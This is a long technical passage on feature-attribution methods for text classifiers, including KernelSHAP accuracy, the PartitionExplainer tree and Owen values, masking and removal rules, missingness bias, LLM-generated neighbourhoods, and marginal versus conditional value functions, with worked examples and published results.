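KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a text reduced to one word and a text missing one word, and the least weight to texts missing about half their words. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's weights heuristic, which is fair, since nobody has derived them from a principle. But LIME's weights favor texts that resemble the original, a preference that Shapley's properties rule out. A one-word text may be the cleanest test of that word, but the classifier's training data may not have included such short texts.

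### How good are the estimates on real texts?

KernelSHAP still has to sample its masks when a text has more than a few words. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. KernelSHAP was more accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of model runs, particularly with a regression method that favours sparse solutions.

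Yang and colleagues report less favourable results on text. They explained two BERT classifiers. The first labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the second decides whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset). They could not compute exact Shapley values, so they used permutation sampling with 25 orders as the reference. The table gives the average rank correlation with this reference, where 1 means the tokens are ranked identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

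| Estimator | Seconds per review | Correlation, reviews | Seconds per sentence pair | Correlation, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 3.5 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 33.4 | 0.51 | 20.4 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 123.3 | 0.70 | 89.5 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 183.7 | 0.84 | 128.1 | 0.75 |
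| Amortised model | under 0.05 | 0.61 | under 0.05 | 0.42 |

Permutation sampling does not reach 1 because its rankings vary each time it is repeated, so 0.84 and 0.75 are the highest scores to expect in practice. The sample sizes are not directly comparable, because a KernelSHAP sample is one masked text, whereas a sample in permutation sampling is a whole ordering of the tokens and requires a model run for each token.

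Comparing the methods by running time is more useful. Permutation sampling with only two orders reached 0.52 on the reviews, slightly better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks. If its running time is proportional to the number of orders, it took about 15 seconds, compared with 33 for KernelSHAP. On the shorter sentence pairs, KernelSHAP did somewhat better for a similar running time. KernelSHAP's advantage on decision trees therefore doesn't carry over reliably to long texts, at least in Captum, the software library the experiments used. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or phrases in a text have large effects, and that a small random sample of masks easily misses the combinations that matter.

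The last row of the table shows their own method, amortised estimation. They computed reference attributions for many texts in advance and trained a second BERT model to predict them from the text. For a new text, this model outputs an attribution for every token in one pass, without running the classifier on any masked version. It was 40 to 60 times as fast as KernelSHAP with 200 masks, and its attributions were closer to the reference on both datasets. The paper describes it as less accurate than KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks, but that is true only of the sentence pairs (0.42 against 0.60). On the reviews, it was more accurate (0.61 against 0.51).

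Yang and colleagues also report mean squared errors, which are harder to interpret. The amortised model's error on the sentence pairs is 0.0096, about half the error of the 25-order method against its own reference. Its error on the reviews is 0.0000045, although two runs of the reference method differ by 0.0066. No model's error against a noisy reference can be that much smaller than the difference between two runs of the reference method, so these figures are probably on different scales. Yang and colleagues treat rank correlation as the main measure.

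This speed requires a lot of computation beforehand. At 184 seconds each, the 25,000 reviews that Yang and colleagues explained in advance would take 53 days on one GPU. They found that about 5,000 were enough, but that is still 11 days, and a different classifier needs a new set. The output is also only a prediction of the attributions, so it may miss a rare word that matters in the text being explained, and the predicted values need not add up to the classifier's score. A compromise is to start from the predicted values and refine them with a few sampled orders. On the reviews, two orders reached 0.64 from this starting point, compared with 0.52 without it, but with five orders the difference shrank to 0.71 against 0.69.

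When Yang and colleagues applied the model trained on Yelp reviews to film reviews, the correlation was about 0.50, and each text took 0.017 seconds. KernelSHAP with 100 masks reached 0.46 in 1.6 seconds. Even so, they advise against relying on such explanations in a new domain without checking them.

### What the SHAP software does by default

By default, the SHAP package uses none of these estimators for text classifiers. In the sentiment example in SHAP's documentation, the default call runs an algorithm called PartitionExplainer. The SHAP explainer in the ferret library also defaults to this algorithm. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that they could not find a paper describing it, so anyone who wants to know how it works has to rely on the documentation and source code.

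PartitionExplainer arranges the tokens in a binary tree of groups within groups and, according to the SHAP documentation, computes Owen values. An Owen value is an average over orders, like a Shapley value, but it includes only the orders in which the members of each group join one after another without interruption. (Owen's original value has a single level of groups. For nested groups the more exact name is Winter value, as a contributor to SHAP pointed out, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* now labels the results "Binary Winter values". Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, treats them at length.)

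The restriction can change the attributions considerably. For example, a classifier might return 1 if a text contains at least one of three cue words, a, b and c, and 0 otherwise. If the text contains all three, the first cue added raises the score from 0 to 1, and the others add nothing. Each cue comes first in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

Now suppose that the tree is ((a, b), c), in which a and b form a group. The orders "a, c, b" and "b, c, a" drop out because c interrupts the group. Four orders remain:

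| Order of joining | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Owen value) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The classifier treats the three cues identically, but c gets twice as much as either of the others. With the tree (a, (b, c)), a would get the larger share. Both sets of values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but violate symmetry. The inequality can grow with more cues. If four cues join the tree one after another, as in (((a, b), c), d), they get 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, while the balanced tree ((a, b), (c, d)) gives each the Shapley value of 1/4. But in "not bad film", every binary tree gives the same values as before, because only two of the words affect the output.

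Grouping can be reasonable, since "New" and "York" arguably ought to share the credit of a single unit. According to the documentation, grouping correlated features in the tree has a similar benefit, because the group's total credit then does not depend on how the classifier reacts when they are split up. Whether this helps with text depends on how the software builds the tree.

### Where the tree comes from

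*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a developer's notes in Chinese on tracing versions 0.39 and 0.40 of the package, gives the fullest account of the text tree. Each token starts as its own group. The program scores possible mergers, makes the highest-scoring one, and repeats until one group remains. The scoring function receives only the two groups of tokens and a list of special tokens, so it has no access to the classifier or to statistics about which words tend to occur together.

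The notes show the full tree for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The first pairs are "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". "Taste" then joins "have no", and later merges form the two halves of the sentence. The result resembles phrase structure, though "no" joins "have" before it joins "taste", the word it modifies. So the tree mostly reflects how the sentence divides into short pieces, and words that depend on each other may not end up in the same group.

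The tree greatly reduces the number of model runs. According to the source code in SHAP's *_partition.py*, the program starts at the top of the tree and, at each branching, scores the text with neither half present, only the left half, only the right half, and both. It then examines each half twice, once with the other half absent and once with it present, and gives each version half of the weight. In the three-cue example, this gives weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A balanced tree of 16 tokens takes 170 runs, besides those for the empty and the full text, while an exact Shapley value would need 65,536 in all. The number of runs grows with the square of the text's length, so 32 tokens take 682 runs and a 256-token review takes 43,690.

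The default limit is 500. Once the program reaches it, the program divides the credit of any group it has not yet split equally among that group's tokens. It examines the groups with the largest weighted effects first, so the limit usually affects groups that seem to matter less. In the example from the notes, "great" and "movie" each get 3.89 in logits, "what" and "a" each get 1.22, and the six tokens of "if you have no taste." each get −0.17. Splitting this tree completely takes 494 runs, but the version of the package in the notes allowed only 248. The number beside "movie" is therefore half of the credit for "great movie" and does not measure the effect of "movie" on its own, although a heat-map would colour both words equally. Identical values on neighbouring tokens may mean that the program did not split their group, and a user can raise the limit.

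In *GrammarSHAP*, Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) timed SHAP methods on a laptop with 20 film-review texts. PartitionExplainer took an average of 2 seconds and KernelSHAP took 3,554, almost an hour. Their own variant of KernelSHAP, which groups words using a grammatical parser, took 183 seconds. KernelSHAP is probably slow partly because it replaces words with material from a set of background texts, since using mask tokens instead made their variant 60 times as fast. They judged PartitionExplainer's groups to be rather coarse and their own explanations more fine-grained, but they based this only on looking at examples.

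Better trees might also save time. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses the same kind of recursion for images but fits the tree to each image, so it needs fewer splits to locate the important regions. It converged significantly faster than methods with inflexible trees. Text has no direct equivalent of an image's visible edges and colours, so a text version would need to group words on some other basis.

### One masked string instead of an average

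The default value function also departs from the 2017 definition. The package hides tokens with a "masker", which turns a mask into an input for the classifier. For tabular data, a masker can return many versions of the input with different values filled in, and the package averages the classifier's outputs over them. The text masker returns only one string, so "there is no expectation averaging", according to the SHAP documentation. This masker replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none, and it can replace a whole run of hidden tokens with one filler.

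So the value of a coalition is simply

v(S) = f(the text with a filler in place of every token outside S)

which is the classifier's score for one particular, rather odd string. The 2017 definition would average over the words that could plausibly have stood there. The two would agree if the classifier's response to the filler happened to equal that average, but nothing in the software checks this. How a given classifier reacts to a mask token is an empirical matter.

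Users can easily misread the base value. In the "great movie" example, it is a logit of −0.69. The debugging notes first describe this as the average tendency of the whole dataset, which is roughly what it would be under the 2017 definition. It was computed from the fully masked text, without any dataset, as the notes later explain. The classifier gave a string of eleven mask tokens a 0.334 probability of being positive, which is a logit of −0.69.

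The "SHAP values" reported for a text classifier may therefore be Owen values that PartitionExplainer computes with mask tokens, or KernelSHAP estimates computed with padding tokens, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Both satisfy local accuracy relative to their own base value, but neither uses the conditional expectation in SHAP's original definition.

### Prompted language models

SHAP needs little change to explain a large language model used as a classifier if the model reveals the probabilities of its output tokens. The log probability of the label replaces the classifier's score, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat classification as the special case of an output one token long. For longer outputs, they average the log probabilities of the tokens in the original answer. If the model returns only text, they score how similar the answer to each masked prompt is to the original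 answer. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* takes a similar approach, using a second language model to approximate the log odds. The attributions then depend partly on the model that measures the similarity.

The amount of computation is the larger obstacle, because prompts can be long and every run is computationally demanding. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first score whole sentences, then split only selected ones into phrases or words. One of their algorithms restricts each coalition to units close to the one being scored, so the number of runs grows linearly with the length of the text. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, likewise work down from documents to sentences to words. They also save time by guessing that a masked prompt will produce an answer already seen for another mask, which the model can confirm in a single pass. They report that this and other engineering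 cut the time for token-level explanations of long inputs from hours to minutes. For free-form answers, they also change the quantity being computed, counting only the cases in which a token raises an answer's probability. In the toy example, a rule of that kind would give "bad" +0.2 instead of 0 and "not" +0.35 instead of +0.3, and the attributions would no longer add up to the change in the score.

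## What happens when a word is removed from the text?

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier assigns the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, a fall of 1.75 in logits, which is a large attribution for a comma. If the comma is replaced with "a" instead, the probability is 0.977 and the attribution only 0.09. With "not", the probability is 0.457 and the attribution 4.01.

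All three attributions describe the same classifier and the same comma, and differ only in what replaced it.

### One comma, five removal rules

| Removal rule | Question that the attribution answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | How would the score differ if the writer had left this token out? | The remaining text may be ungrammatical, and later tokens move forward |
| Mask token | How would it differ if some unknown token stood here? | The fine-tuning data normally contain no mask tokens |
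| Padding token | How would it differ if meaningless filler stood here? | Padding normally comes after the end of a text, not in the middle |
| Ellipsis | How would it differ if the writer had trailed off here? | An ellipsis is ordinary punctuation with a tone of its own |
| Substitution by a language model | How would it differ if another word that fits the context stood here? | The substitutes bring evidence of their own |

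Deletion is sometimes harmless. The review is still an ordinary sentence without its second comma. But LIME often deletes half the words or more, which may leave only "also, great". A transformer also receives the position of each token, so deleting one token shifts all the later ones to new positions. Deletion also shortens the text, which matters if the classifier has learned to associate length with a label.

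Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the other words in their positions. BERT's developers trained it to predict masked words, but people usually fine-tune it as a classifier on complete texts, so Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their comparison.

Padding tokens bring short texts up to a common length, and the software normally makes a transformer ignore them. If one replaces a word in mid-sentence and the network does not ignore it, the input is strange. A cleaner method is attention masking, which leaves the word's token in place but stops the rest of the network from attending to it.

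Replacing removed words with an ellipsis has the advantage that any classifier of reviews will have seen ellipses in training, but reviewers use them to express hesitation and irony. In SHAP's "I like this movie." example, we can't say whether the ellipsis or the mask tokens gave the more accurate result for "like this", because each result measures the effect of a different replacement.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to remove a token: deletion, mask tokens, attention masking, substitution and a vector of zeros. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar transformer, ten times each on film reviews (SST-2) and on sentence pairs (SNLI, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither). They then hid 20%,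 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with mask tokens and attention masking. With RoBERTa on the film reviews, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than attention masking did. With BERT, the zero vector lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

Substitution was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, which is surprising because it produces the most natural texts. Hase and colleagues treat the accuracy that remains as a measure of how familiar the inputs are to the classifier. That seems unfair to substitution, because if a language model rewrites half of a negative review, the result may be positive, and a classifier that labels it positive is counted as wrong.

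### Confident answers to meaningless texts

The masked texts are often out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the texts the model was trained on. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, an early demonstration of what can happen on such inputs, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed one of the least important words as long as the model's answer stayed the same. On SNLI, they shortened only the second sentence of each pair, to an average of 1.5 words. One pair was "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and "Two man is dancing on the street". The model classified this pair as a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977, and still did so with a confidence of 0.706 when only "dancing" was left of the second sentence.

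The sentences were shortened in a way that kept the classifier's answers the same, but people were less accurate when they saw the shortened sentence instead of the full one. Their accuracy fell from 76% to 28% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, and from 76% to 61% on contradictions.

Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest text that kept the label, so their examples are worst cases. Their classifier was also older than today's transformers. A classifier may not behave as badly on randomly masked texts. Still, KernelSHAP gives single-word texts a high weight, so this kind of behaviour can directly affect its attributions.

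Removing a word can make it seem more or less important than it is. Kim and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so an unimportant token, such as a comma, gets too much credit when its removal makes the text look strange. In Feng and colleagues' examples, the model's confidence stays high when it should fall, so words that a human reader needs get too little credit.

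*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) named the general problem missingness bias and measured it, but only on images. Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of photographs and gave them to a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier. Its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the black squares looked like those things. The bias also affected LIME's explanations. When Jain and colleagues repeated them with eight filler colours, the most important regions agreed between colours hardly better than random choices would.

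An image transformer that left out the hidden patches largely avoided the bias. Jain and colleagues suggest that missing features are easier to handle in text than in images, since words can be removed from sentences. But their transformer kept the original position of every remaining patch, and the nearest equivalent for text is attention masking. LIME deletes words and SHAP replaces them with mask tokens, so the image result may not apply to either method.

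### Is this a flaw in the explanation or in the classifier?

One possible reply is that the attributions are correct and the classifier is odd. If replacing a comma lowers the score, an explanation that includes this effect is faithful in the modest sense that it matches the model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues partly agree, writing that for a single trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what caused the fall in confidence.

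They object to such explanations as "socially misaligned" because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned about the word from its training data. The model's response to a filler that never occurred in that data depends instead on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters.

The argument is clearest for a classifier of single words, such as BERT fine-tuned on a sentiment dictionary. If its score for "great" is explained by replacing the word with a mask token, the attribution is the score of "great" minus the score of the mask token alone. Two training runs could produce classifiers that agree on every word in the dictionary but score the mask token at 0.5 and 0.9. If both score "great" at 0.95, its attribution is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

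This is convincing, but it leaves open how large the effect is in longer texts. Hase and colleagues measured accuracy on masked texts but did not measure how much attributions vary with the random start.

### Training on masked texts

Their remedy was to train the classifier on masked texts too. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of removal rule then hardly mattered, with the largest difference, 2.2 points, between attention masking and the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were hidden.

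The added copies can teach the classifier to be uncertain when the remaining words carry little information about the label. If only "the" and "of" remain, the label is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the classifier does best by giving a score near the overall average. A classifier that learned this perfectly would output the probability of the label given the remaining words, which is close to the conditional expectation in SHAP's original definition. Feng and colleagues had tried a more direct approach, fine-tuning their models to be uncertain on the shortened texts. Accuracy changed little, but the average length of a shortened SNLI sentence rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

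Training on masked texts seems to be the best-supported remedy for text, but someone who audits another company's classifier can't retrain it, and a retrained copy is a different classifier whose explanations may not apply to the original. Hase and colleagues also didn't train on texts with only a few words missing, which LIME weights most, and they don't claim that the training fully removes the influence of the random start.

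### Correcting the scores afterwards

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a much cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its outputs. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. It chooses them so that the corrected output on the masked input predicts the label that the classifier gave the complete input. With four labels this means fitting only 20 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate W and b for each share of hidden features, since the bias grows as more is missing.

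The bias from masking can be measured by comparing how often the classifier chooses each label on masked and on complete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the frequencies are equal. If a two-label classifier chose each label equally often on complete inputs but split 78% to 22% on masked ones, the divergence would be about 0.17.

For text, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions and replaced each hidden word with a made-up placeholder. On one set, MedQA, separate corrections left less bias than a single correction and did not reduce accuracy. Retraining worked less well on text than on other data. After retraining, the divergence was 0.17 and 0.15 on the two text datasets and below 0.03 on all three image datasets. This is some reason for caution about Hase and colleagues' remedy, although the models,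 tasks and measures differ.

The measure can indicate a severe bias where there is none. Suppose that 60% of complete texts are positive and that masking removes all the evidence. A sensible classifier would then choose "positive" every time, because that is the better guess. The divergence would be ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is a severe bias on this measure.

Better label frequencies do not guarantee better attributions either. Suppose we explain the single logit z of a sentiment classifier, and the same correction for all masks turns z into az + b. LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are both linear in the scores, so the correction multiplies every attribution by a and leaves the ranking of the words unchanged if a is positive. If b varies with the number of hidden words, every word's attribution shifts by the same amount, so the ranking can change only if a varies. Corrections can affect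 attributions in other ways when there are several labels or when the explanation uses probabilities.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the quality of LIME and SHAP explanations systematically only on brain scans, where the correction improved it. For text, they show examples from MedQA, using GPT-4o-mini. After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a hallmark of the drug side effect in question, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes where the pain is. They say this needs review by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness.

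### Averaging over substitutes

The method of Kim and colleagues, input marginalization, avoids artificial fillers. BERT, in its original role as a language model, estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to stand in the gap. The method then runs the classifier with each candidate and averages the results:

p(label | text without word i) = Σ p(label | text with w in place i) × p(w | rest of the text)

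where the sum runs over all candidates w. The attribution is the log odds of the label for the original text minus the log odds for this average. In the example with the comma, "not" has a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.001 and does little harm.

The candidates include the original word, so a word's attribution generally shrinks in proportion to how predictable the word is, even if the classifier relies on it completely. In "not bad film", suppose that the language model gives "not" a likelihood of 0.5 in the first position and divides the rest between "a" and "really", and that the classifier scores both "a bad film" and "really bad film" at 0.1. The average score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so "not" gets 0.35 on the probability scale, whereas deleting it gives 0.7. With a likelihood of 0.9, it would get 0.07. This is reasonable if the question is what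 the word adds to the rest of the text, but a user who wants to know which words the classifier uses could easily miss one.

The result also depends on the language model that proposes the substitutes. Kim and colleagues explained a BERT classifier of film reviews and found that "movie" scored 0.631 and "film" 0.256, higher than they expected for such neutral words. After they fine-tuned the language model on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.321 and 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. They consider the new scores more reasonable, and the substitutes were probably closer to the classifier's own data, but their judgement rests on how much they think the words should contribute.

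Their quantitative tests favour the method but are not conclusive. One test replaced the highest-ranked tokens of 700 sentences, up to a fifth of each sentence, and measured the area under the curve of the falling score, where lower is better. Their method reached 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding tokens and 0.517 for a token that stands for unknown words. However, the replacements in this test came from BERT, as they did in the method itself, which gives it an advantage. Tests that remove highlighted words also have the out-of-distribution problem. In another test, words that people had tagged as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for padding, but the lower value is better only if the classifier ignores those words.

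Trying every substitute for one hidden token would take 30,522 runs of the classifier, one for each entry in BERT's vocabulary. Skipping candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001 left an average of 791 per token and hardly changed the attributions. At that rate, two hidden tokens would still need around 600,000 combinations. LIME and SHAP often hide many more, so they could use the method only with a small random sample of substitutes for each mask.

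### Neighbourhoods written by language models

Newer methods use a large language model to write the neighbouring texts for LIME. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that also returns the edits most relevant to changing the classifier's decision. Free rewriting produces fluent texts, but it can change many words at once. For example, a paraphrase that turns "great fun" into "a dull evening" removes both "great" and "fun". If the two words always disappear together, the regression can determine only the sum of their coefficients, and any division between them is arbitrary.

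*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) controls more tightly which words change. The method first fixes a mask that marks the words to keep. For each mask, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes one text, in which it must copy the kept words exactly and fill the gaps with new ones. Each explanation uses 20 texts. The model has to preserve the classifier's label in half of them and move the text towards a different label in the other half. The method then fits a linear surrogate model to the classifier's scores, as in LIME.

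The test used 50 sentences that BERT had classified correctly from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (sentences that break the rules of grammar). Mihaila and colleagues compared the attributions with rationales, the words marked as the evidence for each label. They measured agreement with ROC-AUC, the chance that a word inside the rationale has a higher attribution than a word outside it, so random attributions would score 0.5. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods compared, needs access to the classifier's internals.

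| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (PartitionExplainer) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% to 135%, and attribute LIME's result on CoLA to broken texts that give no signal. But an explanation with no signal would score about 0.5. LIME scored 0.255, which means that its ranking of the words did carry a signal but was in the wrong order. Reversing every sign would raise that score to 0.745, and LIME's score on HateXplain from 0.336 to 0.664, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

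A sign error would explain this pattern. By default, LIME's text explainer explains label 1, which usually means "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in a widely used version of HateXplain. The test used only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and only hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, so the words that led BERT to the correct label would get negative weights. In SST-2, label 1 means "positive", which was correct for half of the sentences, so the errors would roughly cancel and leave a score near 0.5, as they did. Mihaila and colleagues used LIME's default settings and do not say how they handled signs, so this is an inference, but the 135% should not count as evidence until someone has checked the signs. A sign error alone can't explain LLiMe's 0.439 on the balanced SST-2 sentences. LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the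 language model refused to paraphrase abuse.

LIME-LLM's lead over SHAP does not depend on LIME's signs, and it is fairly large on SST-2. LIME-LLM leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.016 on SST-2, in a test of 50 sentences.

The controlled design can still add new evidence to the text. If a language model is asked to push "It's also, clearly, great fun." towards the negative label with the second comma hidden, it could well write "not" in the comma's place. The score would fall to 0.457, and the regression would attribute the drop to the missing comma. Kim and colleagues' average gives that substitute a weight of 0.002, but here it could be one of 20 samples. Several gaps also change at once in many samples. For a sentence of more than 20 words, the regression has more coefficients than texts to fit them, so the result depends on the regression's penalty.

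The choice of masks can also bias the attributions. When the aim is to change the label, the method tends to hide words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. These words are then missing more often from samples meant to change the label, so they can be credited with the effects of the language model's other changes. This would bring the attributions closer to what people expect, whether or not the classifier relies on those words.

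The score also depends on the language model. On SST-2, replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 0.681 to 0.578, with the same classifier and sentences.

Agreement with human rationales measures plausibility, not faithfulness, although Mihaila and colleagues describe their results as improved faithfulness. The rationales mark words that people chose as evidence, or that a language model chose and people checked. (For SST-2 and CoLA, the paper's appendix says that a language model chose the words and people checked them, while the main text says that two people labelled the test sentences.) Restricting the test to correct predictions does not help, because a classifier can reach the right label for the wrong reasons. An explanation that highlighted "Posting" was right about the newsgroup classifier, but it would have scored lower on this test.

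## What happens when words are correlated?

In the newsgroup data, "Posting" and "Host" come from the same header line, NNTP-Posting-Host, so a post that contains one almost always contains the other. A classifier could rely on either word or both and be about equally accurate on such posts. Researchers who work with Shapley values disagree about whether an explanation of a classifier that relies on "Posting" alone should give "Host" any credit, and the answer depends on how the value function fills in hidden words.

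Two words are correlated if the presence of one makes the other more or less likely. Correlation is a property of the texts and can be measured without a classifier, whereas interaction is a property of the classifier. Either can occur without the other. A classifier that adds 1 to its score for "Posting" and 1 for "Host" has no interaction between the two words, however often they occur together. The toy classifier of film reviews has a strong interaction between "not" and "bad", and would still have it if no reviewer ever used both words.

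### Three ways to fill a gap

Suppose we explain the headline "Shares in Hong Kong fell" and the current coalition contains only "Hong". The marginal value function fills the other four positions from a random text, without regard to the word kept:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here x_S is the kept words and X_rest is the words a random text has in the remaining positions. If the kept word is "Hong" and the random text is "The minister resigned on Friday", the classifier receives "The minister Hong on Friday". The fillers all come from one text, so they still fit each other, but their connection with the kept word is lost.

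The conditional value function, with which Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP, averages over texts that really do have "Hong" in the third position, such as "She left Hong Kong yesterday":

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

In nearly all of these texts the next word is "Kong", so hiding "Kong" makes almost no difference as long as "Hong" stays.

SHAP's default for text surrounds "Hong" with mask tokens. This is a third value function, which uses a single fixed replacement. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) call Shapley values computed this way baseline Shapley values, and point out that marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline values over many replacement texts drawn from the data.

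If the features are independent, the kept words carry no information about the hidden ones, so the marginal and conditional value functions are the same. When the features are dependent, the two functions generally differ, as Sarpong and Commey note, and so do the Shapley values computed from them.

### An unused word that gets credit

An example with two words shows the difference. Let X₁ be 1 if a text contains word 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and define X₂ likewise for word 2. Each word occurs in half of all texts, and X₁ = X₂ in 90% of texts. So 45% of texts contain both words, 45% contain neither, 5% contain only word 1, and 5% contain only word 2. The classifier uses only word 1, so its score is f = X₁. We explain its score for a text that contains both words.

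| Words kept | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| word 1 | 1 | 1 |
| word 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where word 2 is kept and word 1 is hidden. There, the marginal value function fills in word 1 half of the time, because half of all texts in the collection contain it. The conditional value function fills it in 90% of the time, because 90% of the texts that contain word 2 also contain word 1.

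With the marginal value function, word 1 adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and word 2 adds nothing, so their attributions are 0.5 and 0. With the conditional value function, word 1 adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second, which averages to 0.3. Word 2 adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, which averages to 0.2. The conditional value function therefore assigns two fifths of the total attribution to a word the classifier doesn't use.

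For a classifier that reads only word 1, the conditional attribution of word 2 is (q − p)/2, where p is the share of all texts that contain word 1 and q is the share of texts with word 2 that also contain word 1. If the two words occur together less often than they would if they were independent, q is smaller than p and word 2 gets a negative attribution, even though the classifier doesn't use it.

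This is consistent with the property that a word which never changes the score gets zero, because the property concerns v(S), and word 2 changes v(S) from 0.5 to 0.9. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about the value function with axioms about the model.

### Two classifiers that agree on every real text

The marginal value function has trouble of its own. Suppose now that the two words always occur together, and compare f with another classifier:

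f′ = X₁ + 4(X₁ − X₂)

On any real text X₁ equals X₂, so the bracketed term is zero and f′ gives the same score as f. No test on real texts could distinguish them. But f′ would score a text with only word 1 at 5 and a text with only word 2 at −4.

The marginal value function includes texts that contain one word without the other. Keeping only word 1 gives 3, the average of 5 and 1, and keeping only word 2 gives −1.5, the average of −4 and 1. Word 1 therefore adds 2.5 and word 2 subtracts 2, whichever is added first. The conditional value function never separates the words, so the first word added raises the score from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each word gets 0.25.

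The following table adds the baseline values, with "word absent" as the fixed replacement.

| Classifier and texts | Marginal | Conditional | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, words agree 90% of the time | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 1 and 0 |
| f, words always agree | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
| f′, words always agree | 2.5 and −2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 5 and −4 |

The baseline values have a larger total because they start from a text with neither word, which scores 0, whereas the other two start from the average score of 0.5.

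Ordinary training would rarely produce a model like f′, because developers usually penalise large coefficients. The squares of the coefficients of f′, 5 and −4, add up to 41, compared with 1 for f. But neural networks can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data even when they have no large coefficients to penalise, and someone who wants to mislead an auditor can build such behaviour deliberately.

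### The case for the marginal value function

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) assume that an explanation should describe what the inputs do to the output. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they describe. To find the effect of one input, we should set it to a value and leave the others as they were. This is an intervention, written do(X = x) in Judea Pearl's theory of causality, and it differs from observing that X equals x. A post that contains "Host" probably also contains "Posting", but inserting "Host" into a post tells us nothing about whether "Posting" is there. Janzing and colleagues show that the expected output after an intervention on the kept features equals the marginal value function. Their argument doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another.

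Janzing and colleagues give an example like the one above, in which the two features always agree and the conditional value function gives the unused feature 0.25. They think this is enough to rule out the conditional value function as a way of removing features. Contrary to the usual view, they also think that Lundberg and Lee's marginal approximation was right and their conditional definition wrong, so attempts to approximate the definition more closely make SHAP worse.

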